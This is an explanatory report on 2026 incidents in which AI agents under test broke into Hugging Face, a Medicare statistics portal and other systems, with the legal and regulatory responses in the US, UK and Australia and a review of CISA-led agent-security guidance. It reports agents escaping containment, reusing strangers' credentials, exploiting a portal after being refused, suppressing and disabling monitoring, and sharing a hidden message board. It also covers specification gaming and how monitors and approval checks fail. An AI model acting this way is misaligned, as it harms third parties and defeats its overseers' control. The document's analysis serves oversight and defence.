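Hugging Face did not say which law-enforcement agency it had contacted, and no criminal charges against a developer had been reported by early December. The visible action came from regulators, a Senate subcommittee and the states.

Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide probe of AI developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though the agency may have widened its questions since. The FTC can act against a company that makes misleading public claims about safety. For a first violation of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, it usually obtains an order that restricts the company's future conduct, and it can seek civil penalties if the company breaks that order.

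On 9 September members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about the breach, according to *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026). *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) attributes the inquiry to the Republican senator Josh Hawley and reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Such a letter is a request, but a Senate committee can follow it with a subpoena. A knowingly false answer to a committee's investigation can be a crime even if the company volunteered it. The Senate cannot fine or prosecute anyone, so its inquiry matters mainly for the facts it uncovers and the legislation it may lead to.

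State attorneys general moved faster and have gone further. On 3 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, 15 of them told the company to preserve its records of the breach, including records of any use of "other accounts or services" (quoted in MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes. A preservation letter does not force a company to hand anything over, but destroying records after receiving one is likely to count against it in court.

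Some of the states' public statements are imprecise. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as "released" by OpenAI, although most of the activity came from a model in internal testing. Whether a model has been released affects which laws apply, as the arguments over the EU AI Act show.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, issued a subpoena on 20 August, according to Berkeley law lecturer Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a press release of 24 August, accuses OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served his own subpoena on 30 September. By then he was asking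 about cybersecurity incidents in general. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invites anyone with information about similar incidents to contact the department, so victims and employees can come forward even if an incident falls outside the narrow definitions in SB 53.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Press accounts describe two claims, neither under SB 53. The first is that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and let agents into other people's systems, violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, which means conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the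 potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Bonta's office alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's later disclosure, in October, that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

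In the complaint, Bonta called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They still show how much more a state can learn from a subpoena than from the short statement SB 53 would have required if the breach had met its threshold.

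The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court treated each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a far larger sum. Even so, an order on how OpenAI must run its tests would probably affect the company more than the penalties.

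OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The other developers' incidents partly support that reply. The reply does not address the allegation about misleading statements, which depends on what OpenAI promised and what it knew. No court had ruled on either claim when the press reported the filing.

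### The new federal arrangements

Between June and November 2026, the Trump administration added an executive order, an agreement with developers and two task forces. None of them requires anyone to report an incident.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, predates the Hugging Face breach by more than five weeks. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

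The order doesn't require developers to vet models before general release, although TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* describes it as including "requirements" to do so. The order calls the framework voluntary and says that part can't be read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Because the access period is tied to a planned release, a research model that its developer never intends to release could fall outside the framework, however good it is at hacking. The framework was due by 1 August, but on 9 September a group of advocacy organisations was still asking the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

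Two other parts of the order bear more directly on incidents. The first required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse by 2 July to check newly found software flaws and coordinate patches with companies that choose to take part. A flaw like the one OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July would be an obvious candidate. The second directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally, though it cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

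On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all three. The controls must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which nearly describes the July breach.

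The quoted passages do not commit a company to tell the government or a victim when the controls fail. The auditors report to the company's own board. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* concludes that the accord seems to carry no legal force, and the signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. The accord might still matter in court, because if a signatory publicly claims to have these controls and does not, the FTC or a state could argue that the claim is deceptive, much as California now argues about OpenAI's earlier statements. Nobody has yet tested the accord this way.

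Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is in charge, and the FTC's chairman is among its other leaders. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to an executive order of 29 September, but El Cronista and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* say that order was about replacing the term "artificial intelligence". The Force's powers are also unclear. El Cronista found nothing that gives it a role in enforcing the accord. Its known task is to coordinate agencies and write a report within 120 days, which would be around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

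That report could change developers' position. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the Force will review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing powers. Hindustan Times cites media reports that the Force's charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to notify the government. A recommendation would not create that duty, and Trump has resisted tighter regulation. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports his argument that federal law enforcement can deal with bad actors who misuse AI. That is a reasonable answer when an attacker directs the incident, but there may be no bad actor when the AI acts without instruction.

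Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI, sorts out overlapping investigations and recommends which to pursue first. Its members include the FBI and the department's Criminal, Civil and National Security divisions. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI-related investigation and before they file charges or settle. They can skip the notification if public safety or evidence is at risk.

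National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* finds no separate approval requirement in the memorandum but expects the notices to slow investigations. The memorandum emphasises misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct". An incident that nobody instructed the AI to cause fits that list only if the developer broke the law. The task force will also write guidance on prosecuting AI-related crimes and judging companies' compliance measures, which could show how the department views careless testing.

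The new body also absorbed an earlier task force. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026), the January memorandum that created that task force, criticizes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". The officials who coordinate federal cases over AI intrusions have therefore also taken over the department's campaign against state AI laws, while the states are doing most of the visible enforcement.

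### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main US computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its most commonly relevant provision makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access, and obtain information. The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly send code or commands with intent to cause damage, or to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage. A lesser offence applies when such access causes damage and loss without recklessness. Recklessness can therefore make an intentional intrusion more serious, but it cannot replace the intent to access the computer.

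The UK's Computer Misuse Act has a similar structure. Section 1 applies when a person causes a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers acts against a computer that the person knows are unauthorised, if the person either means to disrupt how the computer works or is reckless about that result. Mondaq points out that "doing an act" in section 3 includes causing an act to be done, which might cover the use of an AI agent. Both offences also require a significant link with the UK, such as a target computer there.

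Neither country's basic access offence requires malice, but a person must have meant to get in. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, TechTarget reports. A lack of malice would not by itself be a defence, since a curious student who deliberately logs in to a stranger's server also commits the offence.

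**The legal case is easiest when an attacker directs the agent.** In the GTG-1002 campaign, the operators chose the targets and approved the exploitation, so they intended access they knew was unauthorised. US law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it, and the UK wording also fits someone who works through a tool. An attacker who lets the agent pick the victims can still have the intent that section 1 of the UK law requires, because that intent need not concern any particular computer. The practical difficulty is identifying the attackers and getting them into a courtroom, which is unlikely when a foreign state is behind them.

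**A developer's test goes wrong.** The developer tells an agent to break into a practice target, and the agent breaks into a real company. The developer would not have committed an offence under section 1, because it intended to access only its own practice system, which it had every right to attack. It did not know that the agent was accessing the real company's computers, or that this access was unauthorised. A prosecutor might argue that the developer did intend a break-in and that section 1 does not require it to have had this computer in mind, but the break-in it intended was authorised. The developer would not have committed an offence under the CFAA either, because nobody intentionally accessed the real company's computers.

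Fischer and Presta explain the gap by saying that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves. That seems slightly off for the July breach, because OpenAI identified itself within days, but no person had the required state of mind.

**A developer continues after warnings.** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken control of its package service. If a prosecutor could prove that managers understood the containment might fail again, that would look like recklessness about whether an agent would reach a stranger's computer. Neither the CFAA nor section 1 punishes that kind of recklessness. According to Mondaq, recklessness under section 3 concerns the harm done by an intentional act against a computer, so it would not seem to apply to someone who didn't know the act would take place.

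The result could change if staff saw agents inside another company's servers and kept the test running to learn more, because they would then know about the access and know it was unauthorised. They could say they never wanted it, but English juries may infer intention when the defendant knew a result was virtually certain, and American courts sometimes reason similarly. Deliberately avoiding the logs might also count against them, since courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The public record does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew of the July intrusion while it was happening.

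A prosecutor would also have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Different people at OpenAI handled the warning signs from May, June and July. A US company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Federal courts have disagreed about whether prosecutors can combine what several employees knew if no single employee knew all of it.

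### Negligence and vicarious liability

A victim can seek compensation for negligence without proving intent. It must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused its loss. Warnings that would be of little use to a prosecutor are strong evidence in a negligence claim, because they help show what a careful company would have foreseen and done. According to Mondaq, such claims will probably raise fewer conceptual difficulties than criminal charges.

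Negligence claims may still fail because courts in both countries are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss, and much of what a breached company loses is the cost of investigation and repair. The CFAA lets some victims sue for such costs, but they must prove a violation of the Act, which requires intent. The Act also expressly bars suits under it for the negligent design of software.

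Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of their work, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. If courts extended this to AI agents, Hugging Face would not need to show that OpenAI had run its test carelessly. But an agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its developer would be vicariously liable. Mondaq calls the question untested. To reach the same result, a court would have to treat the agent as if it were an employee, or hold the developer directly responsible for what its agents do.

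## The Medicare portal breach and Australia's planned law

No Australian law required OpenAI to tell anyone when one of its agents broke into a government website in June 2026. The company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. The government has since promised to make such reports compulsory but does not plan to introduce a bill until 2027.

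### What the agent did

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the task covered medicines for skin diseases in Victorian communities. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers can look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal.

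When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

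Accounts differ on whether the agent saw any credentials. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that there was no evidence it had, but Dinheiro Vivo reported in October that the agent had viewed some. This matters because a password can give access to other systems. Ministers have consistently described the impact as minor.

A reporting rule limited to cyber security evaluations would have missed this incident, because it began with a research question that a health economist might ask.

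### How notice reached the government

On 23 November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The discovery date of 11 August comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026); the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August.

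| Canberra time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 04:00–05:00 | The agent enters the portal |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the intrusion while reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public inbox for security tips |
| 11 September, 14:12 | Services Australia's cyber team sees the email in its daily check |
| 15 September, 17:26 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency |
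| 15 September, 18:00 | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The usual figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, it is 83 days. For almost eight of those twelve weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Only better monitoring could have shortened that period, because a reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware would not yet have begun.

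OpenAI chose to wait the remaining month. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

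OpenAI knew of a hole in a government server from mid-August, but the delay left the portal online for another five weeks, open to anyone else who found the same flaw. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August would have required notice by 15 August.

OpenAI's choice of channel added to the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that when the committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, Kwon said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the address that outside researchers use to report software flaws. Services Australia seems to have handled it much like those reports. Its staff spent the next working days checking that the flaw was real, rated the impact "low", and told ASD four days after they first saw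 the message.

News of the breach then spread slowly within the government. Services Australia had not involved the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether it had, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief had also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent, so for a few days both organisations were deciding when the public would find out.

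OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately, even if it does not fully understand what happened. Kwon told the committee that real-time monitoring of models during tests had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. If that is right, the monitoring did more than the new notification policy to shorten the delay, because the company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

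### Why the existing duties did not apply

Australia has two reporting duties that might seem relevant. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify the privacy regulator and the people affected if someone gains unauthorised access to personal information it holds and serious harm is likely to result. Aggregate statistics and file names are not normally personal information, although figures for very small groups can sometimes identify individuals. On the known facts, the Act did not require Services Australia to notify anyone.

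The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 requires operators to report the most serious cyber incidents to ASD within 12 hours and many lesser ones within 72 hours. It covers specified types of asset in sectors such as energy, communications and health care. The health care assets it covers are hospitals with intensive care units, so a website that publishes Medicare statistics very probably falls outside the Act. A briefing for the minister on 18 September likewise described the breach as having no regulatory implications.

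Even if the agent had taken patient records, neither law would have required OpenAI to report it. Both duties fall on the organisation that holds the data or operates the asset, and Services Australia did not learn of the incident until September. The privacy law also gives an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach. An audit covered in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* found that between July 2019 and June 2025 Services Australia processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed breaches within the required time.

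Criminal law has not filled the gap either. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age reports that Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Australian prosecutors presumably face the same difficulty as those in the US and UK, where the main hacking offences depend on a person's intent.

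### The government's response

The breach sped up a policy change that was already under way. In December 2025 the government dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. By July 2026 it had changed course. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI, which the government intends to put into law.

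On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet began a rapid review of the breach. The review's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting thresholds and pathways, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing offences and penalties, and the security of government systems. Services Australia and ASD, which had both handled the notice, took part in the review and so helped assess how well the government had handled it. The full report remains unpublished, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons.

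On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. One recommendation is for officials to "consider options" for new offences, but some headlines that day, such as HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, treated the offences as decided. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations on reporting are also worded as matters to consider, and create no duty and set no start date.

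Albanese was more definite about reporting than the recommendations were. In CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he describes the recommendations as including "mandatory AI company reporting" of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but only "consideration" of criminal law reform. The government has therefore adopted compulsory reporting as policy, but not yet new criminal offences.

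| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | Announced; needs legislation | Length of the deadline, when it starts, how serious an incident must be |
| Protection for companies that report promptly | Expected; needs legislation | What it covers |
| AI safety regulator | Announced; needs legislation | Size of penalties, start date |
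| Independent assessment of models | Announced; needs legislation | How much access assessors get |
| Criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" | Accepted for consideration | Whether to legislate at all |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Accepted for consideration | Whether to legislate at all |

The government expects to publish more detail on the standards by the end of 2026. Besides reporting incidents and opening their models to assessment, companies would have to keep safety controls in place at every stage of development, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and respond to changes in the rules, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. The regulator could penalise a company that refused an independent check or failed to notify the government "rapidly". Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would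 carry out the checks, while CNA says the regulator would.

Read literally, the reporting trigger of "misaligned behaviour" covers an agent that cheats on an internal test and harms nobody, which is far wider than anything in the laws of California, New York or Illinois. A rule limited to incidents that affect outsiders would still produce a fair number of reports. OpenAI told the October hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of cyber security incidents involving misaligned agents.

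If the deadline ran from when a company had established what happened, OpenAI could have defended most of its month of silence. That would have been much harder if the deadline ran from when the company reasonably believed an incident had occurred, as New York's will. The law will also have to specify who receives the report, or a company could comply by sending another email to a public inbox.

The **"failure to prevent" offence** would apply when a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and has not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty of failing to prevent a bribe that its managers never approved. A prosecutor in a case like this one would ask whether it was reasonable to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the open internet, and would not have to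 show that OpenAI meant it to enter the portal. Parliament would still have to decide how much harm the offence requires, since ministers call the harm in this case minor.

The review also recommended that government agencies get clearer instructions on when to report and escalate incidents, and that they shut down or isolate systems that do not need an internet connection. The government services minister has asked for the data on the old Medicare portal to be moved to a better-protected site.

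### Support and reservations

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary. Kwon said a legal framework would set "clear expectations", since OpenAI had been trying to devise its own standard for voluntary action. Anthropic said it had found no similar Australian case. Both companies spoke a month before the government announced the regulator and its penalties, so their support for a duty to report does not show that they support a criminal offence.

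The opposition Coalition welcomed the plan in general terms. Its cyber security spokesman, Aaron Violi, said safeguards should "promote rather than stifle innovation". HeadTopics quotes a security company, Huntress, supporting the plan and does not quote any industry group opposing it. This may be partly because cabinet agreed to the measures only that morning and government sources would not confirm whether AI companies had been consulted. Objections are more likely once a bill contains deadlines and fines.

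The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, wants the government to set capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. The society's members stand to gain from such requirements, but its concern about who will do the work is reasonable. Services Australia needed several days and outside context from OpenAI to understand an intrusion that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated".

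A parliamentary committee has since suggested answers to some of the open questions. *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a 2 December summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists clear reporting deadlines and independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems among the final report's 46 recommendations. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory incident disclosures to penalise it, though they could still rely on evidence they gathered independently. In the Medicare case, that evidence would have had to come largely from Services Australia's logs, which staff started searching for the agent only after OpenAI emailed to tell them to look.

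Regulating developers abroad will be harder. OpenAI ran the June evaluation outside Australia. According to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, Albanese said the planned standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in the country. The committee suggests that companies training models offshore could meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. That might work for OpenAI, which is helping to build a large data centre outside Sydney. A developer with no business in Australia would have less reason to cooperate, even though its agents could reach the same websites.

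## CISA's guidance on building and running AI systems securely

Governments have mostly given AI companies advice, rather than binding rules, on preventing autonomous cyber incidents. CISA and partner agencies abroad have published a series of guides on AI security, starting in November 2023 with a general guide for anyone who builds an AI system. A May 2026 guide specifically covers AI agents and recommends many of the controls that were weak or missing in that year's incidents. All of these guides are voluntary, but contracts, regulators and courts can still give them some force.

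### The 2023 guidelines

The starting point is *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published with CISA and agencies from 16 other countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose agents later broke into other organisations, contributed to it. The guidelines address "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. They say providers should take responsibility for their users' security, because users rarely know enough to judge the risks. CISA (2023) stressed that the guidelines apply to all types of AI system, "not just frontier models".

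The advice covers four phases of a system's life. In the design phase, the provider should assess threats, including the effects on users, organisations and wider society if an AI component "is compromised or behaves unexpectedly". If the AI can trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems, the provider should restrict those actions and, if necessary, add fail-safes outside the AI. It should also be confident that the task needs AI. It should treat models from outside suppliers as untrusted code, because loading one can run hidden commands on the provider's machine.

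For the development phase, the guidelines mostly cover suppliers and records. Providers should hold AI suppliers to the same security standards as other software suppliers, and be ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems. They should know where their models, data, prompts and logs are, and be able to restore a known good state after a compromise. They should also document the sources of the training data, the system's intended scope and its likely failures. The guidelines warn that AI projects are likely to accumulate a lot of technical debt (shortcuts that save time now but need repair later) because development is fast and many of the interfaces are new.

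In the deployment phase, the provider secures the infrastructure and prepares for release. Under the guidelines, providers should control access to models, data and training systems "in research and development as well as deployment", and keep environments that hold sensitive code or data separate. They should also protect model weights against theft and publish cryptographic fingerprints so others can check that a model file is unaltered. They should release a system only after security testing, including red teaming, in which testers attack the system.

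This phase also includes brief advice on incident management, based on the assumption that incidents are inevitable. Response plans should cover different scenarios and change as research advances, and responders should be trained in AI-related incidents. Providers should keep offline backups of critical resources and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, so that customers can investigate too. The guidelines set no deadlines and do not call for providers to warn outside organisations harmed by their systems.

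In the operation and maintenance phase, a provider should measure its system's outputs and performance closely enough to notice sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that affect security. It should also log inputs such as prompts, within the limits of privacy law, so that it can investigate a compromise. It should test major updates as it would new versions, because a change to the data, model or prompts can change how the system behaves. Providers should also share what they learn from problems and let outside researchers report flaws.

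### The 2025 guides on data and industrial equipment

Two later guides apply these ideas to particular problems. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. It covers risks from data suppliers, deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data, and drift, where the data a system receives in use comes to differ from its training data.

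The guide lists ten practices, among them encryption, access controls and secure deletion. Several of them help an organisation prove where its data came from. For example, it can record every change to a dataset in a signed, append-only ledger, so that nobody can tamper with the data unnoticed. Organisations that buy data or models should also consider requiring the supplier to certify formally that it knows of no compromised data in them.

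This guide has limited relevance to the 2026 incidents. It mostly covers data that corrupts a model, whereas the agents entered Hugging Face through software that processes uploaded datasets and attacked the machine that read the data. The guide's advice to check a dataset for malicious material before accepting it is relevant to both problems.

CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The document covers the computers that control physical equipment such as generators and dams. Its four principles are to understand AI's risks, consider whether AI suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. It advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

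The guide favors designs that send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in. One example is a maintenance system that reads operational data and gives staff recommendations but cannot change anything. Where an AI does control equipment, a person should be able to intervene, and the plant should be able to return to conventional or manual operation. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines, which would also help investigators of an intrusion establish whether an agent or a person carried out a given step.

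### The five risks of agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, is the first guide in this series devoted to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the NSA and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to assume, until standards mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

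The guide sorts the risks into five categories and illustrates each with invented cases:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. A purchasing agent can reach a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits its access and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change.
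- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices made when setting up the system. A customer support agent has its permissions checked only at start-up. After an attacker compromises an outside scheduling component, the agent goes on relying on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way its developers did not expect. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require a restart.
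- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small flaw makes several agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some of them then produce false results, which other agents accept as true.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an error. Several agents share the work of approving payments, one payment goes wrong, and the scattered logs do not show which agent or design decision was responsible.

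The uptime example is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal while defeating its purpose. A small real case soon followed in Australia, where an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the user had not explicitly approved this and the agent could not undo it. The country's cyber security centre linked the case to the guide's warning about behaviour. The harm was trivial, but as in the larger incidents, it affected someone who had nothing to do with the agent.

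### Access, logging and human approval

The guide recommends the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires. Every agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and its credentials should expire when the job is finished. The system should check permission for each request, grant special access only when an agent needs it, and refuse any agent that is not on a register of approved agents. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

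Organisations should introduce agents in stages. An agent starts with a simple task and few permissions, perhaps in a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely), and gains independence as evaluations show how it behaves. If it fails, the organisation reduces its access. This works well for a company adopting an office assistant, but it is less useful to a developer testing the most a new model can do, because that test has to give the model considerable freedom from the start.

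The logs should cover an agent's internal reasoning, inputs, outputs and use of tools, with a single record of exchanges between agents. Agents should not be able to write to the logs. Several independent monitoring systems should check the logs against what the agents report, and unusual behaviour should trigger an alert or a pause. According to the guidance, this is hard because agents produce long, repetitive records in which important entries are easy to miss, and they can act faster than people can watch.

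A person should approve any action where a mistake could cause serious harm, such as resetting a system, connecting to an outside network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. An agent's request to delete logs, for example, should wait until someone has reviewed it.

Human approval can only work at a few points. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July breach covers about 17,600 actions, too many for anyone to have reviewed one by one. A single check on connections to the internet would have been manageable, provided the agents could not bypass it. Approval can also become a formality. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the human operators took only minutes to approve hours of Claude's work. They wanted the work to succeed, but a busy employee may be no more careful.

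The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published another notice on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach. The notice mentions live monitoring and ways to interrupt or halt agents, and refers readers to the May guide.

### How the advice fits the 2026 incidents

The May guide came out after the January and April intrusions by Anthropic's models, but seven weeks before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal and ten weeks before other OpenAI agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. The table compares the main failings of 2026 with the closest advice, which comes from the May guide unless the table gives another date.

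| Failing | Closest recommendation | Did the authors foresee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Network access: OpenAI's agents escaped through an internal service; Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake | Isolate agents; require human approval for outside connections | Partly. They recommend the right controls but treat a sandbox as a safe place to test |
| Credentials: agents found other people's exposed credentials and used them | Use credentials that expire quickly and belong to one agent | Partly. They expect attackers to steal an agent's credentials, not agents to collect a stranger's |
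| Monitoring: OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, and found the Medicare intrusion almost eight weeks late | Monitor agents live, with automatic alerts or pauses | Yes |
| Contact between agents: about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated shared a message board | Record all exchanges; test agents in groups | Partly. They mention hidden channels, but as a danger from a compromised agent |
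| Responsibility: Anthropic and its evaluator, Irregular, misunderstood each other about internet access | Agree roles with suppliers and integrators (2025); say who answers for errors | Only in general terms. The advice is written for suppliers and their customers |

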